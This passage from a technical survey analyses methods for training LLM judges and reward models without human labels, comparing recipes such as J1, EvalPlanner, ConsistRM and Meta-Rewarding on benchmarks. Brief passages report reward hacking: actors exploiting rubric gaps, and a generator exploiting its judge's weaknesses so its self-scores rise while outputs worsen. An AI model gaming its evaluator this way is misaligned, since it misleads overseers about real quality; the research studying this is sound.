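Reinforcement learning alone accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, though the paper concludes that it is not enough. Rubrics, task types and imitation each add 0.6 or 0.7 points, about one standard error, so their combined gain of 1.9 points is more convincing than any one of them. Imitation may also have made training more stable, since a 14B model trained without it had a sharp drop in reward near the end.

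Another comparison shows why RewardBench is a poor test of whether reasoning helps. A judge fine-tuned on the same data to give only a verdict scored 90.9 on RewardBench, half a point less than RM-R1. The gap was 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB, another benchmark for reward models. EvalPlanner's small gain from written reasoning before DPO might therefore have been larger on a different benchmark.

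A judge can write a sensible rubric and still get facts wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without imitation chooses a long, tidy list of symptoms. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40%, marks the list down for items it labels untypical, including vision loss, and chooses the other response. But the disease can cause vision loss by damaging the retina, which is a well-known complication. The reward for a correct verdict would have reinforced this mistake along with the good rubric.

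### Training the criteria more directly

*CDRRM* (March 2026) trains separate models to write rubrics and to judge. A teacher model supplies rubrics, and a smaller model learns to generate them. The teacher then justifies preferences under the generated rubrics, and the judge learns from those justifications. The rubrics therefore have their own training target, unlike the plans in EvalPlanner's DPO rounds. The drawback is that the smaller models depend on the teacher and are likely to inherit its blind spots.

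*FairJudge* (2026) trains one judge to work with different rubrics. The rubric is usually part of the input, but in some examples the judge has to write it. GRPO then rewards judgments that remain stable across evaluation settings, such as pairwise and pointwise judging. J1's results suggest caution about rewarding consistency, since a judge can become more consistent by repeating the same mistake. The actor may also exploit explicit criteria. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey covering DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, warns that models trained on rubrics can raise their scores through gaps in the rubric without giving better responses overall.

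GRPO trains the judge's criteria, because the outputs in a group can have different plans or rubrics and each output's advantage applies equally to all its tokens. But if a judge chooses the right criteria and then misreads a response, GRPO lowers the probability of both the criteria and the misreading. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (September 2026) identifies this as a weakness of rewarding verdicts alone and proposes learning from written feedback that explains a preference and names the decisive criterion. If that feedback comes from people or a stronger model, though, the judge is no longer improving by itself.

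## Checking what improved, and how many human labels remained

Papers that train a judge "without human labels" mean different things by the phrase, and a builder who copies a recipe may find that it needs labels after all. Four separate claims are possible:

- The training data contain no preference labels, so nobody marked one response as better than another.
- The seed model had not learned from human preferences either.
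- Human labels played no part in choosing the settings or the final checkpoint (the saved version of the model that the paper reports).
- The recipe used no ground truth of any kind, including answer keys.

The table lists the human input in the main recipes so far and in ConsistRM, a method from 2026.

| Recipe | Preference labels in training | Seed model | Labels in choosing settings or checkpoint | Answer keys |
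|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | Human-ranked examples before the loop, none in it | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Correlation with human judgments, for the number of judgments per response | None |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | None | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | None reported | None |
| EvalPlanner | None | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | None for the checkpoint | MATH |
| J1 | None | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | RewardBench | MATH |
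| ConsistRM | Human labels, to filter the pairs | Qwen3 models | None reported | None |

No recipe here supports the claim about the seed, because all of them start from models that had already been trained as assistants. For the Llama models, that training included human preference rankings, so the loop may be drawing out preferences that the seed had already learned from people. A run from a model without preference training would test this, but none of these papers reports one.

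*Self-Taught Evaluators* comes closest to the other three claims. Wang and colleagues chose their checkpoint by accuracy and position bias on held-out data. Their human-written prompts carry no labels but determine which tasks the judge practices on. A builder without user prompts could have a model write prompts instead. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reused prompts from Yuan and colleagues that a chat model had generated from eight examples at a time.

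The MATH answer keys in EvalPlanner and J1 are not preference labels, and one key can check any number of responses. But that part of the method only works for subjects where someone has written down the right answers.

Saha and colleagues selected EvalPlanner's checkpoint using 150 held-out pairs from WildChat and 150 from MATH, with constructed labels. They also compared plan formats and numbers of plans on RewardBench, and the final recipe uses the settings that scored best there. RewardBench results may therefore have influenced the method, although they weren't used to select the checkpoint.

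Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to select the J1 checkpoint, which tends to inflate J1's score on that benchmark, though probably only slightly. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, or roughly one point, while the 8B judge gained 16 points over its seed. Someone building a judge in a field without such a benchmark would need another way to choose a checkpoint.

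Two other cases show how much the wording matters. Li, Fan and Brantley (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, train a reward model for images to score a web caption above an altered version of it. They use no human preference labels in training, but they use labeled data to choose which layer of the underlying network to read from. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models without annotated preference pairs, but it still depends on people because it learns from feedback that real users gave in conversation, which is cheaper than annotation.

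### How ConsistRM uses human labels

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on its own majority verdicts. In each round, the model writes eight judgments of a pair. The method averages their verdicts, adds the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and uses the sum as the new label. If the two averages cancel, the judgments receive no reward. Otherwise, each judgment receives 1 if it agrees with the label and −1 if it disagrees.

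Judgments that agree with the label earn another 0.1 if their written reasoning is among the most similar to the others'. When all eight verdicts agree, this bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO's standardization turns even a small difference into a full-sized training signal.

The pairs come from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human preference labels, and Liang and colleagues used those labels to filter them, although they describe the method as free of human annotation. According to the paper's appendix, they removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label, which left 12,098 pairs for the 8B model.

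The filter requires a human label for every pair, including the ones it discards, but it doesn't give the model correct labels. It may even make the model's own labels worse, because when the model's judgments on a remaining pair are unanimous, they are all wrong. Dropping every pair with unanimous judgments, right or wrong, would require no human labels and would be a fairer test of the claim.

### The judges on five other benchmarks

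RewardBench is a poor basis for comparing these judges because it influenced the design of at least two of them. The next table uses other benchmarks and groups each judge with its seed.

| Judge | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 56.4 | 54.7 | 32.3 | 54.0 | 30.2 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 55.5 | 53.0 | 30.2 | 68.1 | 45.3 |
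| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct** | – | – | 50.3 | 64.9 | 44.4 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | – | – | 50.9 | 80.0 | 56.6 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator (seed not stated) | – | – | 48.3 | 73.6 | 46.8 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct** | 65.9 | 65.7 | 48.6 | 69.5 | 52.2 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 65.6 | 70.2 | 56.6 | 82.1 | 65.4 |
| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 60.0 | 82.7 | 69.3 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1, no judge training | 66.1 | 71.1 | 46.0 | 80.8 | 54.6 |
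| **Qwen3-8B** | 63.8 | – | 54.3 | 75.8 | – |
| Trained on HelpSteer3 human labels | 65.4 | – | 55.4 | 78.2 | – |
| ConsistRM | 67.7 | – | 56.9 | 78.3 | – |

The Qwen3 figures come from Liang and colleagues, and the others come from Whitehouse and colleagues or Saha and colleagues. The Self-Taught judge in this table scores 90.0 on RewardBench and the one in the original paper scores 88.3, so they are different judges. Its row is under Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct only for comparison.

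Saha and colleagues built FollowBenchEval themselves, so it is less independent of EvalPlanner than the other tests. For RM-Bench, Saha and colleagues describe their scores as position-consistent accuracy, but Whitehouse and colleagues report the same scores for the same models as accuracy in a single order. One description must be wrong, so the J1 scores in the RM-Bench column may not be comparable with the rest.

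Comparing scores from different research groups is less reliable than comparing scores from the same group. *ReflectRM* (2026) also tested the untrained Qwen3-8B and reports 85.0 on RewardBench, 78.5 on RM-Bench and 62.9 on PPE Preference. Liang and colleagues report 81.6, 75.8 and 63.8 for the same model. The 3.4-point gap on RewardBench is almost as large as the 4.0-point gain from ConsistRM's training. Differences in prompts and generation settings probably explain the gap.

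Without training as a judge, Qwen3-8B scored 54.3 on JudgeBench, 12 points more than J1 8B and close to the best 70B EvalPlanner. A builder is likely to gain more from starting with a newer model than from training an older one as a judge.

With Llama-3.3-70B as the seed model, the gains were large on everything except human preference. J1 added 7.2 points on PPE Correctness, 11.4 on JudgeBench, 13.2 on RM-Bench and 17.1 on FollowBenchEval. EvalPlanner's gains were smaller but followed a similar pattern.

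EvalPlanner gained 8.0 points on JudgeBench over Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.6 over Llama-3.1-70B. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so each gain has a standard error of up to 3.8 points. Both results fit a true gain of about four points, so the gain may not depend on the seed model. The Self-Taught judge's deficit of 2.0 points against Llama-3.1-70B is also within the error.

The smaller models improved less consistently. EvalPlanner 8B scored 54.1 on PPE overall, below its seed's 55.5, but beat the seed by 14 points on RM-Bench and 15 on FollowBenchEval. J1 8B improved on all five tests and reached 59.8 on PPE overall.

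### Steadier verdicts and better ones

The JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval scores are position-consistent, meaning a judgment counts as correct only if it is right with the responses in both orders. A judge can therefore score higher by depending less on position, even if it is no more accurate in either order.

This explains most of J1 8B's gain on JudgeBench. Its position-consistent accuracy rose from 32.3% to 42.0%, but its average accuracy over the two orders rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%, which could be chance. On PPE Correctness, average accuracy rose by 4.4 points, a clear improvement given the large number of pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues do not report the 70B seed's accuracy in each order, so the same check is not possible for the larger judge.

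The two parts of PPE provide the fairest comparison between correctness and human preference, because both are large and their scores do not reward steadier verdicts. PPE Correctness combines five benchmarks with checkable answers, and J1 70B improved on all of them:

| Part of PPE Correctness | What it covers | Seed | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 72.1 | 79.0 |
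| MATH | Competition mathematics | 73.1 | 86.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| MBPP-Plus | Short programs | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| IFEval | Checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 62.3 | 67.3 |

The gain is largest on MATH, which also supplied training pairs. Without MATH, the average gain is still 5.8 points, so the judge learned something that carries over to other subjects. The 5.0-point gain on IFEval is a useful correction to the 17.1-point gain on FollowBenchEval. Both test whether responses meet stated constraints, but the IFEval figure does not include a bonus for steadier verdicts.

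### Agreement with human votes

The pairs in PPE Preference come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two responses and vote for the better one. J1 70B matched these votes 0.4 points more often than its seed (95% interval roughly −0.9 to +1.7), and EvalPlanner matched them 0.3 points less often. The training made the judge much better at recognizing correct answers but hardly changed its agreement with voters.

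This contrast does not hold for every judge. J1 8B gained 3.9 points on human preference and 4.5 on correctness. ConsistRM gained 3.9 points on human preference with Qwen3-8B and 1.8 with Qwen3-4B. Self-Taught Evaluators' results also differed between its two tests against human judgments, with a gain of 5.5 points on HelpSteer2 and almost none on MT-Bench.

HelpSteer2 may differ because people rated each quality of a response separately. When Wang and colleagues used it as training data, they combined the ratings with weights of 0.8 for correctness, 0.65 for helpfulness and −0.4 for verbosity. If their test used the same weights, the label depended more on correctness than on any other quality. A judge that got better at finding errors would then agree more with people on HelpSteer2, even if it got no better at predicting their other preferences.

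### What the constructed pairs teach

One explanation is that a model does not learn human taste from constructed pairs. The worse response in each pair has a clear defect, such as reaching a wrong result or answering a different question. A voter on Chatbot Arena may instead be choosing between two competent answers based on tone, length or layout.

The choice of training data affects what a judge learns. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different preference datasets. A model trained on 100,000 Arena votes scored 69.4 on PPE's human preferences, 11.3 points above one trained on pairs of code samples, but its lead on PPE Correctness was only 3.0 points. The Arena model had an advantage on the human preferences because PPE's votes come from the same site. It scored only 52.2 on RewardBench 2, where a model trained on a general mixture reached 66.7, so learning to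 predict votes did not make it a good judge overall. None of the papers on the label-free judges above reports a RewardBench 2 score.

Even the choice of constructed pairs can affect the judge. Li and colleagues trained two versions of their image judge on different halves of the same set of altered captions. The two tied on the main benchmark but differed by 6.4 points when judging hallucinations, which are claims that the image does not support.

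Constructed labels seem to be enough for constraints. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) builds its preference labels from prompts with progressively more constraints. Replacing these labels with manual ones did not significantly improve results on held-out data, which fits the large gains EvalPlanner and J1 made on constraint checking.

But constructed pairs cannot be the whole explanation. The Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason by imitating 800,000 outputs of a larger model and was not trained on J1's pairs, yet it also gained 5.4 points on PPE Correctness and only 0.2 on PPE Preference. Training on human labels did not help much with predicting votes either. Liang and colleagues' judge trained on HelpSteer3 labels gained 1.6 points on PPE Preference, less than the 3.9 gained with ConsistRM's own labels. These are single runs, and variants of J1 8B that differ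 only in prompt, output format or training settings range from 59.1 to 60.7 on this test. The comparison is therefore too weak to conclude that a model's own labels are better than human ones.

### Noise and a possible ceiling

Human votes are noisy, and noise shrinks any gain. Suppose that a recorded vote matches the majority view with probability $r$, that the judge matches the majority view with probability $a$, and that their errors are independent. The measured agreement is then

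$$m = ar + (1-a)(1-r) = (1-r) + (2r-1)\,a,$$

so an improvement in $a$ appears in $m$ at only $2r-1$ times its true size.

Two annotators who each match the majority view with probability $r$ agree with each other in $r^2 + (1-r)^2$ of cases. The agreement rates of 63% and 66% that Zeng and colleagues cite therefore correspond to an $r$ of about 0.76 and 0.78. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports similar figures, with the majority label of three annotators matching an individual annotator's label in 80% of cases for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness. These figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own label counts toward the majority.

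With these values, $2r-1$ is between 0.5 and 0.6. If J1 70B had improved as much on the majority view as it did on correctness, its 7.2-point gain would appear as about 4 points on PPE Preference. The upper end of the interval is 1.7 points, so noise alone does not explain the result.

Noise and the content of the training pairs together seem to be the most plausible explanation for the 70B results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that correctness decides only three in ten votes and the judge improved on nothing else. A 4-point gain on correctness would then produce an expected gain of 0.3 × 4, or about 1.2 points, which PPE Preference is too small to distinguish from zero.

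The remaining possibility is that there is a ceiling on how well models can predict votes. Llama-3.3-70B, OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 score 65.7, 71.3 and 76.5 on PPE Correctness, but 65.9, 65.7 and 68.0 on PPE Preference, so models that differ widely in ability predict votes about equally well. J1 8B and ConsistRM fit this pattern too, since both started with lower scores and had more room to improve. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 59.4 without any judge training, so J1 8B's 60.3 may also come more from better reasoning than from the pairs it was trained on.

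More recent models are not much better. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) tested three judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on human comparisons, excluding prompts with objectively correct answers. Each judge agreed with people about 70% of the time. This figure could be higher, because all three judges favored the second response, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in more than 60% of cases, and people did not. Under the noise estimates above, a judge that always matched the majority view would score 76% to 78%.

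A ceiling might apply especially to judges that put their reasons into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict human preferences from written criteria with models that also learn directly from the texts. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but less in creative writing and peer review. They did worst on community votes, which Chatbot Arena collects. But the study did not cover chat responses, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the preference that written criteria didn't capture is tacit knowledge.

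DeepSeek-GRM, which writes out its judgments, scored lower than a 27B reward model that outputs only a number and was trained on the same number of labeled examples. The gap was 3.6 points on PPE Preference, which measures agreement with human votes, and 6.9 points on PPE Correctness. If having to put judgments into words were the main limit, the gap should have been larger on human votes.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

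The easiest experiment, since it needs no new votes, is to split PPE Preference into prompts with an objectively correct answer and prompts without one, and score the seed and the trained judge on each part. A gain only on the objective prompts would mean that the judge had learned about correctness but not taste.

To measure the effect of noise, a builder could collect several votes on each of 500 pairs and look only at those where the voters agree. If the seed is right on about 80% of 500 such pairs, a true gain of seven points would be nearly three standard errors. If there were no gain on these pairs, the builder could rule out noise as the main cause.

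Testing for a ceiling requires training the same seed twice with the same algorithm, once on constructed pairs and once on an equal number of human votes. If the judge trained on votes also stays near 66%, the source of the labels is not the problem. The test votes should come from a different source than the training votes, because a judge can learn to predict votes from cues that have little to do with quality. *IsoVRBench* (2026) found that on common video preference benchmarks, knowing which two systems made the videos was enough to predict 74% to 78% of the human labels. A reward model trained on human preferences beat one trained on constructed labels by 1.7 to 5.2 points on three tests. The model trained on constructed labels won by 3.8 points on a fourth test, which included two systems absent from the human-trained model's data.

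## Training judging and responding in the same model

When a self-rewarding loop also trains the judge, the judge and the actor can share one set of weights or use separate copies. With shared weights, a builder can mix response and judgment data in the same batches or alternate between them, and can train the judge in every round or only in the early ones. Judge training can affect the responses by making the labels on response pairs more accurate and, if the weights are shared, by directly updating the model that writes the responses.

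### Meta-Rewarding's schedule and length rule

Meta-Rewarding trains one model to both respond and judge, over four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. In rounds 1 and 2, a single DPO run trains the model on up to 5,000 response pairs and up to 5,000 judgment pairs. Rounds 3 and 4 use only response pairs, because the meta-judge's bias had grown. The judge still changes in those rounds, because training on responses updates the weights it shares.

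The loop also has a rule against long responses. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores among the seven responses to a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a *tier parameter* between 0 and 1. The chosen response is the shortest one that scores at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min}$. The rejected response is the longest one that scores at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$. With scores from 3.0 to 4.6 and $\rho = 0.4$, these limits are 3.96 and 3.64. Suppose the seven responses look like this:

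| Score | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 2,600 | 2,100 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,700 | 1,300 |

Without the rule, DPO would favor a 2,600-character response over a 1,300-character one. The rule instead makes a 1,500-character response that scored 4.0 the chosen response and a 2,400-character response that scored 3.6 the rejected one.

The drawback is a smaller gap in quality, which shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.4 in this example. In general it can shrink to $(1-2\rho)(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$, which is 0.32 here. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages of eleven scores has a standard error of 0.21. A gap of 0.32 is only about 1.5 times that, so some pairs will have the wrong label by chance.

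### Comparing the responses with the right control

The main result of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is a rise in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.92% for the seed model to 39.44% for the final model. Much of that rise would have happened without judge training. The proper control for judge training is the Self-Rewarding baseline, which used no judgment pairs.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2, Self-Rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
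|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

On AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding finished about 4 points ahead of Self-Rewarding, and this is the part of the gain that could come from judge training. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points for two independent samples of 805 prompts, but it is probably smaller here because both models answered the same prompts. On Arena-Hard, the final 95% intervals overlap, at 26.8% to 31.2% for Meta-Rewarding and 25.3% to 29.5% for Self-Rewarding. The published results give one run of each method, so the variation between runs is unknown.

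Results are somewhat more favorable to Meta-Rewarding on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers in two-turn conversations out of 10. Meta-Rewarding led by 0.30 points after round 2, 0.36 after round 3 and 0.26 after round 4.

### Was it the judge training?

The AlpacaEval lead did not follow the judge training closely. It was 2.28 points after round 2, when judge training ended, and only 0.58 after round 3. It then jumped to 3.95 in round 4, which used no judgment pairs. A better judge could have a delayed effect, but the two methods also differed in other ways:

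| Round | $\rho$, Self-Rewarding | $\rho$, Meta-Rewarding | Epochs, Self-Rewarding | Epochs, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last two columns show which checkpoint the researchers kept. The control is described as having the same length rule, but setting $\rho = 0$ turns the rule off, so the control used it only in round 4. In round 1, both methods instead dropped pairs whose chosen response exceeded 2,500 characters.

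The researchers seem to have picked $\rho$ to keep response length steady, since both final models average about 2,000 characters. Meta-Rewarding needed a stronger correction because, without the rule in round 4, its responses would have averaged 2,212 characters, compared with 2,063 for the control.

The round 4 setting alone probably does not explain the gap. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 in the control's last round increased its length-controlled win rate only from 34.68% to 35.83%. But no control used the rule in rounds 2 and 3, and the paper gives no win rates for Meta-Rewarding at other values of $\rho$.

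The amount of training could matter more. With a batch size of 32, one epoch over 5,000 pairs takes about 156 updates, while four epochs over 10,000 pairs take 1,250. Meta-Rewarding may therefore have had up to eight times as many updates as the control in round 2. Some of its advantage could come from the extra updates, regardless of what the judgment pairs contained.

The two final judges agreed with GPT-4 almost equally often on their self-chosen pairs. This is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because the final judges never labeled any training data. The round 3 model labels the pairs for round 4. Among the round 3 models, agreement on self-chosen pairs was 63.43% for Meta-Rewarding and 61.13% for the control, and Meta-Rewarding led by 3 points on GPT-4's pairs. Taken at face value, the self-chosen figures mean about a fifth more training signal per pair. A slightly better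 judge may therefore have contributed to the jump in round 4, but the data don't establish this because both differences are within sampling error.

Several experiments would settle the attribution, and the paper reports none of them:

- Run Self-Rewarding with Meta-Rewarding's values of $\rho$ and the same number of updates.
- Train a separate copy of the model on the judgment pairs and use it only to label responses. Any gain must then come from better labels.
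- Train the actor on the judgment pairs but take the response labels from the control's judge. Any gain must then come through the shared weights.
- Swap the chosen and rejected judgments at random. If the responses improve as much as before, the meta-judge's choices were irrelevant.
- Repeat the main comparison with several random seeds.

### How judging practice can change the responses

With shared weights, the effect of one task on the other depends on how their gradients line up. Write $g_A$ for the gradient of the actor's loss and $g_J$ for the gradient of the judge's. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the judge's loss changes the actor's loss by about

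$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_J .$$

If the product is positive, practice in judging also improves the responses (*transfer*). If it is negative, it makes them worse (*interference*).

Round 1 of Meta-Rewarding is a rough test of whether training on judgment pairs directly affects responses. The same starting model labeled the response pairs for both methods, and both had the length rule off, so a better judge cannot explain any difference. Meta-Rewarding led by 0.92 points on AlpacaEval 2, 1.9 on Arena-Hard and 0.09 on MT-Bench, but all three leads are small enough to be chance. The judgment pairs apparently didn't make the responses worse, and any direct benefit was modest.

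Transfer looks stronger in mathematics. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to judge whether their own solutions were correct. They labeled the solutions using an answer key and rewarded the models only for correct verdicts, not for solving problems. They trained other copies for the same 1,000 steps on solving alone or on a combination of the two tasks. The table gives average problem-solving accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks.

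| Model | Solving only | Judging only | Mixed batches | Judging first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Training on judging alone worked about as well as training on solving. In this experiment the judge never labels anything for the actor, so the effect must come through the shared weights. The judging-only models also solved problems with less text. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens, about a quarter of the solving-only model's 4,458.

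This comparison does not show how much either kind of training added, because it leaves out the untrained model. Chen and colleagues do include it in a test where the 1.5B model answers by majority vote. On that test's four benchmarks, the untrained model averages 23.1%, the solving-only model 23.4% and the judging-only model 25.1%. So for the smallest model, the judging-only version matched a solving-only version that had hardly improved on the untrained model.

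In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and reported its scores before reinforcement learning. Their model judged solutions from a second model as well as its own. All the training problems were mathematical, but the tests also covered science, coding, general knowledge, logic and instruction following. The last column shows scores on one of these non-mathematical tests.

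| Training | Mathematics | Other tasks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Solving only | 76.1 | 73.7 | 79.9 |
| Judging only | 75.9 | 77.8 | 85.9 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8 | 78.1 | 86.4 |
| Mixed, then solving | 79.7 | 75.0 | 80.4 |

Training on judging mathematical solutions raised the average score on the other tasks by 3.3 points, while training on solving the same kind of problems lowered it slightly. In mathematics, training on either one alone added about 2 points, and training on one after the other added almost 6. Mathematical answers stayed at about 22,000 tokens after training on judging alone. They became shorter only once the model also trained on solving, so judge training does not always produce the shorter answers that Chen and colleagues found.

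The transfer probably occurs because checking a mathematical solution often involves solving the problem again, so rewarding correct verdicts partly rewards correct solutions. Judging a chat response has less in common with writing one, which may be why Meta-Rewarding's first round shows so little effect. Transfer also occurs outside mathematics. *Gradient Coupling* (2025), a study of agents that act over several steps, found that adding judgment data to the initial fine-tuning improved the agent's actions. The paper's explanation is that learning to classify actions as good or bad makes the model's representations of the two more distinct.

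### Responding does not reliably improve judging

Yuan and colleagues attributed the late rise in their judge's accuracy to transfer in the opposite direction, from following instructions to judging. The newer experiments give this explanation little support. Chen and colleagues had their models judge solutions written by another model. Training on solving changed the accuracy of these judgments by +0.4 points at 1.5B, −4.6 at 3B and +4.4 at 7B, compared with gains of 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 from training on judging. They conclude that better solving doesn't produce better judging, but this is too strong for the 7B model, which gained almost as much from training on solving as from training on judging.

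*S2J* (2025) trains a judge with two rewards, one for solving the problem and one for judging the responses. The judge became worse on every measure when trained with the solving reward alone, and it did best with both rewards.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) compared different models and found that those better at answering questions were usually also better at judging answers. This can seem to conflict with the results above, but stronger models typically had more and better training of every kind. The correlation is useful for choosing a seed model, but it is little help in predicting how another thousand steps of response training will affect that model's judging. Judging skill therefore needs to be measured separately in every round, even if the responses are improving.

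### Mixing, alternating or judging first

Chen and colleagues found that, at all three model sizes, alternating between the tasks worked better than training on judging first, which worked better than mixed batches. They argue that the gain comes from separating the two objectives. The gradient formula is a reason for some caution about this explanation, because a small step on one task followed by a small step on the other has, to a first approximation, the same effect as one step on both. A real difference would have to come from something else, such as long blocks of one task, the optimizer, or the number of examples of each kind.

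The ranking is also less stable than the averages suggest. Three of the six benchmarks are small sets of competition problems, two with only 30 problems each. On the three larger benchmarks, the 7B model averages 46.2 with mixed batches, 46.3 with judging first and 46.0 with alternation, against 44.7 for solving only. Its lower overall average with mixed batches therefore comes entirely from the small sets. The 3B model still scores about 3 points lower with mixing than with alternation on the larger benchmarks, so the schedule may matter more for some models than for others.

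Duo and colleagues found no loss in mathematics from mixing judging and solving, but a clear loss elsewhere. When the first stage mixed the two in equal parts, the final IFEval score was 80.4 instead of 86.4, and a coding score was 56.4 instead of 63.9. They suggest that the two objectives interfere with each other. But mixing could produce much the same results merely by reducing the amount of judging practice, since half the examples in the mixed stage were problems to solve. Measuring $g_A \cdot g_J$ during training, or doubling the length of the mixed stage, would help distinguish these explanations.

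Neither experiment is a self-rewarding loop, because an answer key supplied the rewards. The closest comparison with self-assigned rewards comes from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*. They trained one model with GRPO on batches that mix three kinds of data:

- On reasoning problems, a rule checks the answer.
- On preference data, the model scores several responses and earns a reward for ranking them as the labels do. The reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed.
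- On open-ended prompts, the model writes eight responses, scores all eight in a single judgment and trains on those scores.

The open-ended prompts enter only after 100 steps, so the model has some practice in judging before it rewards itself. Judge training then continues to the end, unlike in Meta-Rewarding. Continuing is less risky here because the labels come from existing preference datasets instead of the model's own meta-judge.

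Lu and colleagues varied the share of preference data. With equal parts of the three kinds of data, the AlpacaEval score was 44.84. It fell to 42.86 with twice as much preference data and to 42.11 with three times as much, while the mathematics average stayed between 34.9 and 35.8. The AlpacaEval decline is small enough to be chance, but it could also have happened because the share of open-ended prompts fell from a third to a fifth. The results show little sign that training the model to judge harmed its responses.

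Training a model without the preference data would show whether that data improves responses. Lu and colleagues trained such a model, and it scored only 62.39 on RewardBench, but they don't report scores for its responses.

### Shared or separate weights

A single model saves memory, and its judge can change along with its actor. Lu and colleagues compared their shared model with a separate judge that trained on the preference data first and then stayed frozen. The AlpacaEval score was 44.84 for the shared model and 42.24 for the separate one. The shared model also led by 3.0 points when training began from a fine-tuned checkpoint, by 2.5 with Qwen3-8B and by 5.3 with a variant of Llama-3.1-8B. (The ordinary Llama model became unstable and collapsed.)

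The shared judge's four leads over the separate judge are fairly convincing together, although the size of the first is doubtful. That lead comes from the best of four data mixtures, and the average across all four is 43.1, less than a point above the separate judge. The shared judge also keeps learning, is trained on reasoning problems, and uses the same weights as the model that writes the responses, so any of these differences could explain the gain.

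The paper also claims that the shared model became a better judge than the separate one, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench. The 85.15 came from a version trained without open-ended prompts, which scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. The paper doesn't give a judging score for the version with the best responses, so its results don't show that one model can achieve both the higher judging score and the best responses.

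A separate judge can also be worse from the start. When Starling-RM-34B, an external reward model, chose the response pairs in round 1 of the Meta-Rewarding experiments, the trained model's length-controlled win rate was 24.63%, slightly below the starting model's and 3.2 points below that of the paper's own method. The paper suggests that the reward model may have favored long responses.

The main danger of sharing one model is that training the actor can damage the judge. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, freezing the judge stopped nearly all further decline after a bad first update. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) compared five runs with a shared judge and five with a frozen one, using image generators that score how well their own images match the prompt. No gradient flowed through the reward in either case, so the shared judge changed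 only as a side effect of training the generator.

With the shared judge, the model's scores for its own images rose while the images became worse. On a fixed set of good and bad images, the judge's ranking ability fell from 0.81 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The frozen judge stayed at 0.81, but the generator learned to exploit the judge's existing weaknesses. Performance on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and by 9.4 with the shared one, so most of the loss occurred even when the judge did not change.

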